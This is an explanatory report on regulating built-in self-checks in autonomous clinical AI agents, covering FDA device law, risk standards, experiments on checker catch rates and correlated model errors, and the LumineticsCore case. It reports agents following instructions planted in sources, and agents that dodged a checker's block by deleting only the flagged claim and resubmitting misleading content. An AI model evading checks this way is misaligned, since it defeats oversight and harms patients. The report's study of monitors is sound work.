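# How Regulators Should Treat Built-In Self-Checking in Autonomous Clinical AI Tools

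## Self-checking in clinical AI and how medical devices are regulated

Some medical artificial intelligence (AI) tools check their own work before they act. A self-check is any step in which a product assesses its own input, output or proposed action before releasing a result or acting, and the checker is the component that performs it. For example, an eye-screening program may reject a blurred photograph, and an insulin program may block a dose above a set limit.

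Self-checks matter more as companies build clinical AI agents. These systems carry out several steps of care, such as questioning a patient and renewing a prescription, with little or no human approval. The self-check may be the only safeguard that can stop a wrong decision from reaching the patient. Regulators have to decide how much a built-in check proves, and what people outside the company should test before the tool acts on patients.

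### Example: renewing a blood pressure prescription

In this invented case, Ruth is 61 and takes 20 mg of lisinopril a day for high blood pressure. Her tablets are running out, so she opens a renewal app. The app's AI agent asks about dizziness and recent readings, looks up her pharmacy record and last blood test, and drafts a 90-day renewal. A checker approves the draft. The pharmacy receives the prescription four minutes after Ruth opened the app, and no doctor has seen it.

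Three weeks earlier, a heart clinic in another town started Ruth on spironolactone. Both this drug and the one being renewed can raise potassium, and together they can raise it enough to disturb the heart's rhythm, so a doctor who knew about the spironolactone would want a fresh blood test before renewing the older drug. The clinic's prescription has not reached the record that the agent reads. The agent asked only about changes to her "blood pressure tablets", and Ruth did not think to mention the new drug. The renewal is a false pass, meaning a wrong output or action that the checker lets through.

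The company could have built that checker in several ways. One is a set of fixed rules, such as a maximum dose, a table of drugs that interact, and a bar on renewal when the last potassium result was too high. Hospitals are familiar with this kind of software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that regulates drugs and medical devices, gives examples in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), including a program that warns of drug interactions and one that flags low potassium when a doctor orders the heart drug digoxin. Anyone can read a fixed rule, and it gives the same answer every time. In Ruth's case, the table may well contain the right pair of drugs, but the rule does not fire because only one of them is on her list.

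A confidence threshold relies on a score that the model gives its own answer. The company might let the agent renew at 0.95 or above and send everything lower to a pharmacist. Declining to answer is called abstention, and handing the case to a human is called escalation. The threshold helps only if answers with low scores tend to be wrong more often. Ruth's file looks like thousands of routine ones, so its score would probably be high.

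The company might instead prompt the same model a second time with a question such as "is this renewal safe?" This costs little and may catch slips such as a miscopied dose, but the model will still lack any knowledge it lacked the first time.

The checker could instead be a second model, perhaps built on a different foundation model (a general AI model, often from another supplier, on which a company builds its clinical product). In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026), Basile Njei of the Yale School of Medicine proposes a similar idea, independent "verifier agents" that would continually validate the models in use in clinics. These would monitor a product over time, whereas Ruth's checker has to approve or reject each renewal before it goes out.

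A second model with different training will probably make some different mistakes, but it cannot detect the spironolactone either if the company feeds it the same record. Errors that both the acting system and its checker miss are shared blind spots, and missing information can easily cause them. The same article describes a sepsis algorithm that has no data on a patient's kidney failure and might recommend fluids and an antibiotic, which could be fatal. A second algorithm using the same data could easily make the same recommendation.

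### What a manufacturer can claim for a self-check

A manufacturer that advertises a self-check may be claiming that the check exists, that it works, or that it makes the whole product safe, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

The checker's existence is the easiest thing to show. Design documents, the code and a log are enough, together with a test in which the checker stops an obvious error that someone has planted.

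To show that the check works, the manufacturer needs a catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the checker stops. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 renewals and gets 200 of them wrong. With a catch rate of 90%, the checker stops 180 and lets 20 through. In general, if the agent errs at rate *e* and the checker has catch rate *c*, the share of all cases that end as false passes is *e* × (1 − *c*). In this example, that is 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2%. The manufacturer should also report how often the checker stops correct work. If it stops 5% of the 9,800 correct renewals, the pharmacist receives 490 needless referrals in addition to the 180 necessary ones.

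A catch rate holds only for the kinds of error in the test. A developer who plants errors such as doses ten times too high may find that the checker stops nearly all of them, but still learn nothing about cases like Ruth's. Small tests also mislead. A checker that stops all 50 wrong renewals in a test could still have a true miss rate of nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The benefit of adding a second checker depends on how many of the same errors both miss. If two checkers each catch 90% of errors and fail independently, they let through 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, which is 2 of the 200. If they miss exactly the same errors, they let through 20. A regulator can't tell which is true from the two catch rates alone. Someone has to run both checkers on the same wrong outputs and count the errors that both miss.

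Whether a self-check makes the whole product safe depends on factors that a catch rate doesn't measure: how badly the 20 false passes hurt people, how quickly the pharmacist gets to the 670 referrals, and how many patients run out of tablets in the meantime. US law also assesses the product as a whole. Under the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*, the safety and effectiveness of a device depend on the people it is meant for, the conditions of use in its labeling, and how its probable benefit to health compares with its probable risk. Evidence of effectiveness normally means well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones where appropriate, though the FDA may accept other valid scientific evidence.

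For Ruth's app, that suggests studying the complete product, including the pharmacist, in patients like those who will use it. Such a study carries more weight as external validation, in which the developer neither chose nor controls the test cases or the standard for what counts as correct.

### When software is a medical device

The FDA's device rules apply to software based on its intended use. The U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally* defines a device as, among other things, a product intended for use in diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. The definition includes "any component, part, or accessory", so a checker built into a device falls under the same rules as the rest of the device.

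A product's intended use depends on more than how the company describes it. The federal regulation, eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, bases it on the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labeling. Labels and advertisements can show that intent, but so can the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution. If Ruth's app were sold as an administrative refill service, the FDA could still point out that it is designed to decide whether she keeps taking a drug.

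In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some software from the definition of a medical device. The exclusions cover software for running a health care facility, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping patient records, and storing or displaying certain data, as well as some decision support (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). A single product can have both excluded and regulated functions. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025), a brief for the Bipartisan Policy Center, gives the example of a tool that transcribes clinical notes. It would likely fall outside FDA oversight, but if the same software also suggests diagnoses or treatments, the FDA could regulate those functions. Similarly, the appointment reminders in Ruth's app could stay outside FDA oversight while the renewal function falls under it.

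### Risk classes and routes to market

The law sorts devices into three classes. Class I devices need only general controls, which apply to every device and include registration, quality management and the adverse event reports collected in MAUDE, the FDA's public database. Class II devices also need special controls, such as performance standards or surveillance after release. Class III devices are those for which neither set of controls would give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and which support life, are substantially important in preventing impairment of health, or present a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury. They need premarket approval, the most demanding route.

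Most AI devices are in class II and reach the market through a 510(k) submission. The Congressional Research Service put the number of authorized AI devices at about 1,450 in June 2026, most of them cleared this way. The manufacturer must show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, called the predicate. Under the U.S. Code, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have either the same technological characteristics or evidence that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Sandalow and colleagues note that a 510(k) often involves no clinical trial. The FDA can request only the minimum information necessary to decide whether the devices are equivalent.

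This fits a self-checking agent poorly. If the predicate device sends its output to a doctor and the new product sends it to a second model, the manufacturer would have to argue that replacing the doctor raises no different questions of safety. That argument looks hard to make, although the statute leaves the judgment to the FDA.

According to FDA guidance, a product with no predicate starts in class III by default, even if its risk is low. The manufacturer can use the De Novo route to ask the FDA to classify the new kind of device in class I or II. The agency can do so if general controls, alone or with special controls, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The National Institutes of Health's *De Novo Pre Submission Meetings* (2023) describes the review as a standalone determination, with no comparison to an older product.

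A De Novo decision also affects later applicants, because the device becomes a predicate for other companies and its special controls are likely to set the standard for similar products. By statute, a manufacturer that recommends class II must include a draft of those controls in its request. The first company to bring a new kind of self-checking agent through De Novo would therefore also propose the first version of the rules for its competitors. If the final controls required only that a checker be present, later applicants could meet them without reporting a catch rate, whereas controls that required a catch rate on errors chosen by an outside body would make all later applicants produce one.

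Authorization applies to the product as the FDA reviewed it. Later changes generally need a new submission, unless they fall within a predetermined change control plan that the agency has authorized.

### The exemption for decision support

Decision support software escapes the device definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

- it does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor;
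- it displays, analyzes or prints medical information, whether about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines;
- it supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional; and
- it enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in nonbinding guidance. Critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute, according to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. The agency issued a revised version on January 6, 2026, and a corrected one on January 29.

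In the revision, the FDA loosened its policy on one point that matters for prescribing. Software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options still fails the third criterion. But the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider.

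This does not help Ruth's app. FDA writes that software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Its examples include a program that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes.

The software might be exempt if the company changed it so that the agent drafted the renewal and Ruth's own doctor decided whether to sign it. The doctor would need enough time and information to disagree. The FDA recommends describing the inputs, method and validation studies in plain language, and identifying missing, corrupted or unexpected data in the output. In one FDA example, a mammography follow-up tool trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites remains a device because the doctor cannot tell which inputs it used or what drove its recommendations. Software for urgent decisions also fails the fourth criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to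 review its recommendations.

The exemption makes sense only because the doctor checks the software's output. A checker inside the software doesn't count toward any of the four criteria. An on-screen note that a second model has approved the renewal doesn't let Ruth's doctor review the basis for that decision, and it may encourage automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. The same drug interaction table can therefore be exempt when used to warn a doctor but part of a device when used to clear an agent to act alone.

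Doctors may not actually review the basis for a tool's recommendations. At FDA's March 2026 town hall for industry, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, agency staff said that a tool built on a large language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review. When asked what usability testing would demonstrate this, they had no specific recommendations. A manufacturer can therefore rely on a human check without much proof that it works. This is a reason for caution about the exemption, but it doesn't justify asking less of software checkers.

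### Verification, validation and risk control

Manufacturers of medical devices must run a quality system. Since February 2, 2026, FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) has incorporated ISO 13485 and the definitions in ISO 9000, and the agency notes that the framework "now specifically requires risk management". ISO 14971 gives more detail on managing risk, and IEC 62304 on the life cycle of medical software. FDA slides on software submissions list both standards.

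Verification means confirming, with objective evidence, that a product meets its specified requirements. Validation means confirming that it meets the requirements for its intended use. Take a rule in Ruth's app that blocks renewal when the last potassium result is above 5.0. Engineers verify it by feeding in a result of 5.1 and watching the app refuse. The rule can pass every such test and still fail patients, because the limit is wrong for some of them or because the latest result never arrives. Only validation would reveal that. (The terms have moved around: FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* now carries a note that the new regulation does not use "design validation", and that its elements sit in clause 7.3 of ISO 13485.)

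Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer lists the ways its product could hurt someone, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and uses risk controls to reduce the risks that exceed limits it set beforehand. The standard ranks safer design first among these controls, followed by protective measures in the product, then warnings and training. For Ruth's app, a safer design might keep the agent away from drugs that need blood tests. The checker is a protective measure, and a message asking patients to list every new medicine is a warning.

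A self-check therefore counts as a risk control, and ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to verify separately that each control is in place and that it is effective. These duties correspond to the first two claims, that the check exists and that it works. The manufacturer must then look for new risks that the control creates, such as patients left without tablets, and judge whether the product's overall remaining risk is acceptable given its benefits. This is close to the third claim, which a company cannot establish by testing the checker alone.

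IEC 62304 is stricter about where a control is located. It grades software from A to C by the harm a failure could cause, with C for death or serious injury, and higher grades have more demanding development requirements. Under the 2015 amendment, the manufacturer has to assume the software will fail, and can argue for a lower grade only on the basis of controls outside the software system. An independent software system can qualify as such a control, but a second prompt to the same model inside the same system would not.

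However, the standard does not cover validation, and the FDA now has less guidance of its own on clinically validating software. On January 7, 2026, it withdrew its 2017 document on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). The decision support guidance it issued three weeks later still lists a document with the same title among existing policies and links to the website of an international regulators' forum.

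Neither ISO 14971 nor IEC 62304 sets a minimum share of errors that a self-checker must catch, or requires the manufacturer to test the checker on errors that someone else has chosen. The manufacturer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

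## Experiments on whether AI systems catch their own errors

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give regulators some outside evidence on how well self-checks work. Most use exam questions or invented patient records, so their error rates do not apply directly to products in use. The experiments are more useful for showing which kinds of check tend to work and which errors those checks miss.

### The share of released actions that are wrong

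Only released actions reach patients, so a regulator needs to know how many of those are wrong. This depends on the agent's error rate *p*, the checker's catch rate *d*, and its false alarm rate *f*, which is the share of correct actions that it stops. The share of released actions that are wrong is:

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose Ruth's renewal app gets 5% of its drafts wrong, and its checker has a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%. Of 1,000 drafts, 50 are wrong and 950 are right. The checker stops 45 of the wrong ones and 95 of the right ones. That leaves 5 wrong renewals among the 860 released, or about 0.6%. A catch rate of 30% would leave 35 wrong renewals among 890, or 3.9%, which is not much better than the 5% with no checker.

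Of the 140 referrals the pharmacist receives, 95 (68%) are for correct renewals. This proportion rises as the agent improves. If the agent were wrong only 1% of the time, the same checker would send 108 referrals per 1,000 drafts, and 99 would be false alarms. A pharmacist who sees eleven needless referrals for every necessary one may start approving them without much thought.

### Checking an agent's actions before they take effect

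The experiment closest to Ruth's app comes from radiology. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, tested six agents on 48 invented cases. The agents had to record whether anyone had passed on an urgent finding, draft notes for a cancer meeting, or update the status of a follow-up scan. For 43 of the cases, the researchers also wrote a version with a plausible but misleading statement, such as one in a transfer letter that named the wrong side of the body.

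Each agent worked through all 91 versions under three setups. The first had only ordinary access permissions. The second added 11 fixed rules, which checked, for example, that a cited source existed and was current. The third added a language model that reviewed each entry before the system saved it.

With permissions only, 19.4% of runs contained at least one high-severity error, meaning one that could immediately affect care. The fixed rules lowered this to 16.7%, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding the model checker lowered it to 13.2%, about a third less than with permissions only.

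The rules worked best when an error left a trace in the record. In one run, a CT scan showed an unexpected clot in the lungs, and there was no record that anyone had told the treating doctor. The agent's summary of the scan listed a different finding, from the previous day's chest X-ray, as already communicated. A reader could have assumed that someone had passed on the CT results too. A rule blocked the entry because it cited a report from a different examination.

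Misleading statements that looked well supported were harder to stop. With both layers in place, 17.4% of the runs with a misleading document still ended in a high-severity error. Agents opened that document just as often in runs that went well, and 58% of their wrong written statements cited it. Agents that made errors had usually read the document and wrongly relied on it.

In development tests, the model checker stopped 24 of 25 scripted attacks (96%) in which an agent followed instructions planted in its sources. This rate applies only to planted instructions, not to errors such as a mistaken letter from another hospital.

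With both layers running, only 191 of 595 blocks (32%) stopped a wrong action; the rest were false alarms. The agents completed about as many tasks as before, because they received the reason for each block and could revise the entry twice. In a hospital, each false alarm would require another revision or take some of a clinician's time.

Allowing revisions also weakened the justified blocks. A high-severity error remained in 41 of the 170 runs with at least one justified block. Sometimes the agent removed only the claim that triggered the block and resubmitted the misleading content. A test of a checker should therefore cover what ends up in the record as well as how many wrong entries the checker blocked.

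When the researchers replaced the checker with a larger, stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, for two of the agents, errors did not fall further. The choice of agent mattered more, with error rates under permissions alone ranging from 7.3% to 27.1%. The study used only synthetic cases in German, without images, and the effect on any single agent was too uncertain to establish.

### Asking a model to review its own answer

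According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying could make their answers worse. Recent medical experiments have found both small improvements and small declines.

*Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (Zhan, Cui and Zhang, 2026) tested two OpenAI models from 2024, which answered medical questions and then reviewed their reasoning up to ten times. On 1,273 questions from US licensing exams, accuracy rose from 87.8% to 88.8% for GPT-4o and from 74.8% to 76.0% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. On 500 questions about research abstracts, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.0% for GPT-4o and from 71.6% to 69.6% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o accepted its first answer more than 85% of the time on every set of questions.

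A larger, preregistered experiment gave a similar result. *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering* (Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways of prompting seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on five medical datasets. Methods with several rounds of verification lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points.

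Models may miss their own errors partly because of how the prompt presents the work. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models corrected errors in text that the prompt presented as someone else's, but often failed to correct the same errors in their own output. The rate of this blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, none trained for extended reasoning. Adding a word such as "but" or "however" after the error led the models to correct some of the errors they had missed.

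*Cross-Context Review* proposes running the review in a new session, so that the model receives its earlier work as outside text. The idea is plausible, though the paper does not measure the blind spot directly. A manufacturer that uses one model as both agent and checker should at least say whether both roles run in the same session.

Models can do better on some tasks when they try again. In *Comparative Evaluation of Five Multimodal Large Language Models*, the prompt "Please reconsider" raised accuracy on urine test images by an average of 7.6 percentage points. When a model processes an image again, it may detect details it missed the first time.

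### Confidence scores and accuracy

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models' stated confidence matched their accuracy. Each model answered 100 questions in each of 20 medical specialties and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers grouped the answers by stated confidence and measured the gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its answers that were correct. The average of these gaps is called the expected calibration error, and a value of 0.10 means an average gap of ten percentage points.

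Averaged across the models, calibration error ranged from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. A company that uses pooled data to set one confidence threshold may therefore set it too low for some specialties. Raising the threshold stops more confident errors but also withholds more correct answers. More accurate models were not always better calibrated. Gemini 2.5, for example, ranked second for accuracy but fifth for calibration.

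Calibration figures also do not distinguish harmful errors from harmless ones. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 200 radiology questions. A radiologist had marked which wrong answers could plausibly cause meaningful harm. They asked each question repeatedly and measured confidence by how consistently the model chose the same answer. When the models were given only the question, their average confidence was 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for the potentially harmful ones.

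High-risk errors made up 12.0% of all answers, and high-risk errors with confidence of at least 80% made up 8.0%. A confidence threshold of 80% would therefore have released about two-thirds of the high-risk errors.

Confidence scores that a model states in words seem particularly weak. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, models presented 88.4% of their worst errors with high confidence. A developer can instead use the probability the model assigns internally to its answer. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that these probabilities predicted accuracy better than stated confidence in every model tested, although the difference for GPT-4o was small.

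Disagreement between repeated answers can also reveal some errors. Eryılmaz and colleagues asked each question ten times and withheld the half of the answers with the most disagreement. Accuracy on the remaining half rose by 10.2 percentage points for questions about long patient records, but by only 4.3 points for predicting whether emergency patients would be admitted or sent home. The method cannot flag an error that the model repeats every time.

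Models fairly often give the same wrong answer repeatedly. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) sampled eight answers to each question from a small open model. On US licensing questions, all eight agreed in 746 cases, and 100 of those answers (13.4%) were wrong. The researchers then searched for evidence against each unanimous answer and asked the model again. Wrong answers changed more often than right ones (14.0% to 26.5%, compared with 3.3% to 5.5%), but most wrong answers did not change. Their full method answered about 55% of the unanimous questions, with an error rate of 9.0%, and gave no answer to the rest.

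### Checks that use outside information

Giving the models better information reduced high-risk errors more than asking the same question repeatedly. When Wind and colleagues supplied a short explanation written by a clinician, the rate of high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. Because the clinician already knew the correct answer, this is an upper limit on the benefit, and developers should not expect a product to reach it. With passages retrieved automatically from Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site, the rate fell only to 9.6%. Asking a question up to 20 times and taking the most common answer changed the high-risk error rate by less than one percentage point in the eight models tested this way.

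*VeriFact* (2025) describes a system that checks AI-written hospital summaries against the patient's own record. It retrieves relevant notes and decides whether they support each statement. Its decisions matched the clinicians' consensus for 92.7% of sentences, whereas individual clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7%. However, most of the AI-written statements were supported, so high overall agreement could hide a lower catch rate on the unsupported ones.

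Software around the agent can catch technical failures. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) introduced faults into the tools that agents use to read and change patient records. The agents then failed 32.2% to 67.8% of the tasks they had completed when the tools worked properly. Adding a layer that verified the data an agent read, and determined what had happened when the response to a change was unclear, raised the share of tasks completed safely by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points. In Ruth's case, such a layer might prevent a duplicate prescription after the pharmacy's server fails to respond.

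These checks work because they give the product a fact that the agent lacked or got wrong: which examination a report belongs to, what the notes say, or whether a change went through. They are only as reliable as the source they use, so they would not help with the gap in Ruth's record.

### AI graders compared with clinicians

To measure a catch rate, someone has to decide which outputs were wrong. Review by doctors is slow and expensive, so companies may prefer to grade the outputs with another AI model. If the grader makes mistakes, the catch rate will be wrong too. The FDA asks about the use of AI graders in its 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices.

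AI graders vary widely in how often they agree with clinicians. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found agreement rates from 66% to 96% across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. AI graders can do well on narrow tasks. In one study that *Artificial Authority* describes, an AI grader scored record summaries in 22 seconds each instead of about ten minutes, and its scores agreed strongly with those of clinicians.

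AI grading is less predictable on broader tasks. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) assembled 9,217 physician scores of clinical reasoning and had eight models grade responses with the same scoring guides. On emergency cases, the best commercial model agreed with physicians 91% of the time, while physicians agreed with each other 88% of the time. On questions about managing patients, the figures were 84% and 95%. On a set of difficult diagnostic cases, Gemini agreed with physicians 68% of the time but Claude and GPT-5 only 28% to 30%, so a company could get very different results by changing its grader.

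Buckley and colleagues also trained a smaller model on between 2 and 46 physician-scored cases per task. On three of the five tasks, it then agreed with physicians at least as well as they agreed with each other. A grader must therefore be validated on each task against clinicians who score the same outputs. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends also validating each scoring criterion separately. It cites a comparison in which the best of five AI judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria.

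Overall agreement is also a poor substitute for a catch rate. If 95% of an agent's actions are correct, a grader that approves everything will agree with the clinicians 95% of the time and catch no errors.

A model may also favor its own output. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that leading models could recognize their own text and preferred it, according to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025). *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early tests confused bias with quality, because a model that writes better answers may be right to prefer them. In medicine, Buckley and colleagues found no systematic pattern of self-preference across four tasks.

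The evidence is stronger that graders accept errors they would have made themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used leading models to mark other models' answers to general multiple-choice questions. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had chosen it too. The effect was often larger for models from the grader's own company.

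### Shared blind spots

Two independent checkers that each catch 90% of errors together miss 1%. If the second catches only 20% of the errors the first missed, the pair misses 8% (10% × 80%).

Models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. A manufacturer that upgrades both its agent and its checker may therefore make them more likely to share errors.

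Wind and colleagues found the same problem in radiology. One group of models they tested, from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek, answered by majority vote. Without outside evidence, the group was wrong on 14.5% of questions, and on 7.0% of questions all three models chose the same wrong option. A product that acted whenever all three models agreed would have acted on about half of the group's errors.

Adding more models brings diminishing returns. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. If two checkers each caught 90% of errors and their misses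 had the same correlation, about 4.5% of errors would get past both.

How much models' errors overlap depends on the task, so a manufacturer cannot rely on a figure from another field. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that a mathematics test included some problems, 5.2% of the total, that none of the models compared solved, while at least one model correctly answered each of 130 graduate-level science questions. It also shows that with three or more models, correlations between pairs are not enough to determine how often all of them fail together.

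Even when one of several models has the right answer, the system needs a way to identify it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. A clinical product could instead send every disagreement to a person, which would catch more errors than a vote but produce more false alarms.

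Some medical studies have found that adding models helps. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested AI advice on consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a necessary test. Having several general-purpose models work together improved the results. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) suggests that structured disagreement may explain such gains. A checker is more likely to notice an omission if it works through the case itself before seeing the agent's proposal.

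The same measurements matter for human reviewers and for a separate supervisory agent, such as the one Stanford is developing under the ADVOCATE program. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that language models may learn the same misleading habits as clinicians, because much of their training text comes from people. It recommends comparing human and AI errors on the same cases.

### How large a test needs to be

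A test of a checker needs enough errors to measure its catch rate precisely, and even a test with many cases may contain few errors. If an agent has a 5% error rate, a test of 1,000 cases contains about 50 errors. If the checker catches 45 of them, its measured catch rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 79% to 96%. With a false alarm rate of 10%, that means anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2% of released actions could be wrong.

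The 950 correct cases help measure the false alarm rate but not the catch rate. The table shows how many cases a tester would need at two error rates, assuming the checker catches 90% of errors.

| Errors in the test | Errors caught | 95% interval for the catch rate | Cases needed if 5% are wrong | Cases needed if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% | 200 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% | 1,000 | 5,000 |
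| 500 | 450 | 87% to 92% | 10,000 | 50,000 |

Better agents therefore need larger tests. A tester can keep the test smaller by choosing difficult cases, but then has to measure the agent's error rate on ordinary cases separately. Otherwise the formula for released errors will give the wrong answer.

Measuring a shared blind spot takes even more cases, because only the errors that the first checker missed are informative. The 1,000-case test has five such errors. If the second checker catches one, its true catch rate on these errors could be anywhere from about 4% to 62%. Collecting 50 of them would take about 10,000 cases.

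Repeated errors of the same kind also add less information than the same number of independent errors. With permissions only, no agent in the radiology agent experiment made a high-severity error on 21 of the 48 cases, while all six made one on three other cases. Eminovic and colleagues therefore based their confidence intervals on the 48 cases rather than the 1,638 runs.

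## LumineticsCore: an eye-screening tool that checks its own images

LumineticsCore is a program that screens people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Its maker, IDx (now Digital Diagnostics), first called it IDx-DR. In April 2018, it became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA authorized to diagnose disease without a clinician also reading the image. Retinal Physician's *ai screening for diabetic retinopathy* lists it as one of three such eye-screening systems that now have FDA clearance.

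The program checks the quality of its photographs before it gives a result. Its pivotal trial, the main study in its FDA application, tested this check and the diagnosis together in ordinary clinics.

### How the tool works

An operator takes two photographs of each eye. One is centered on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. An image quality algorithm then checks that the photographs show the right part of the retina and assesses their focus, color balance and exposure. If they are not good enough, the program reports whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, and the operator retakes them.

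In the trial, operators made up to three attempts to take adequate photographs. If these failed, they used eye drops to widen the patient's pupils and made up to three more. If the photographs were still inadequate, the tool's final output was "insufficient quality" instead of a diagnosis.

When the photographs pass, a second algorithm looks for signs of disease such as bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines them into one result for the patient. According to Digital Diagnostics' *LumineticsCore* page, a patient with more than mild retinopathy should see an eye care professional, and a patient without it should have another test in 12 months.

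The self-check covers only the tool's input. It does not examine the diagnosis, so a clear photograph can still lead to a wrong result.

### The pivotal trial

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 US primary care sites. Existing clinic staff, who had never photographed an eye before, operated the system after four hours of training.

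An outside center, the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, set the reference standard. At the same visit, a certified photographer used a different camera to take stereo photographs that covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's images did, and scanned the retina for swelling. Three readers at the center graded the photographs and scans without seeing the software's output.

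IDx funded the trial, and the authors designed it with advice from the FDA. However, a contractor locked the software before the trial began and kept the results from the company until the data were final. The trial therefore had much of the independence expected of external validation, although people on the company's side still shaped the design.

Of the 900 participants, 892 completed all procedures, and 819 had both a result from the software and a grade from the reading center. The main findings were:

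- **Sensitivity:** the software detected 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease (87.4%). The planned statistical model put this at 87.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 81.8% to 91.2%.
- **Specificity:** it correctly gave a negative result to 556 of the 621 other patients (89.5%). The figure was 90.7% after a correction for the extra high-risk patients that the trial had recruited.
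- **Imageability:** of the 852 patients with a reading center grade, 819 (96.1%) received a result.

Estimated sensitivity and specificity exceeded their targets of 85% and 82.5%. The formal test was easier to pass because it only required ruling out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%.

An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity in an earlier laboratory test. Experts in that test graded the same photographs that the software read, so disease outside the frame could not count as a miss. The trial's wider images showed some of the disease that lay outside the software's photographs. Less experienced photographers and a less selected group of patients probably also contributed to the lower sensitivity in the trial.

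The software missed 25 cases and raised 65 false alarms. All 90 errors came from photographs that the quality check had accepted, so they were false passes. The trial data are not enough to calculate a catch rate, because the software made no diagnosis from the photographs it rejected. A tester would have to run the diagnostic algorithm on those photographs too and count the wrong results.

### How the FDA treated the quality check

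The FDA authorized the tool through the De Novo route, as DEN180001, and created a new class II category for retinal diagnostic software. The agency's decision summary, reproduced on Innolitics' *IDx-DR* page, lists three risks: false positives, false negatives, and operators who fail to provide adequate images. The FDA treated poor images mainly as an operator problem and relied on labeling, training and human factors testing, which examines whether the intended users can operate a device properly.

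The special controls, in section 886.1100 of eCFR's *Title 21*, take the same approach. The manufacturer must provide training in taking good photographs, test its effect, and measure how results vary with the operator and the camera. The manufacturer must also plan for any component failure that could lead to an incorrect report, which would include a failure of the quality algorithm.

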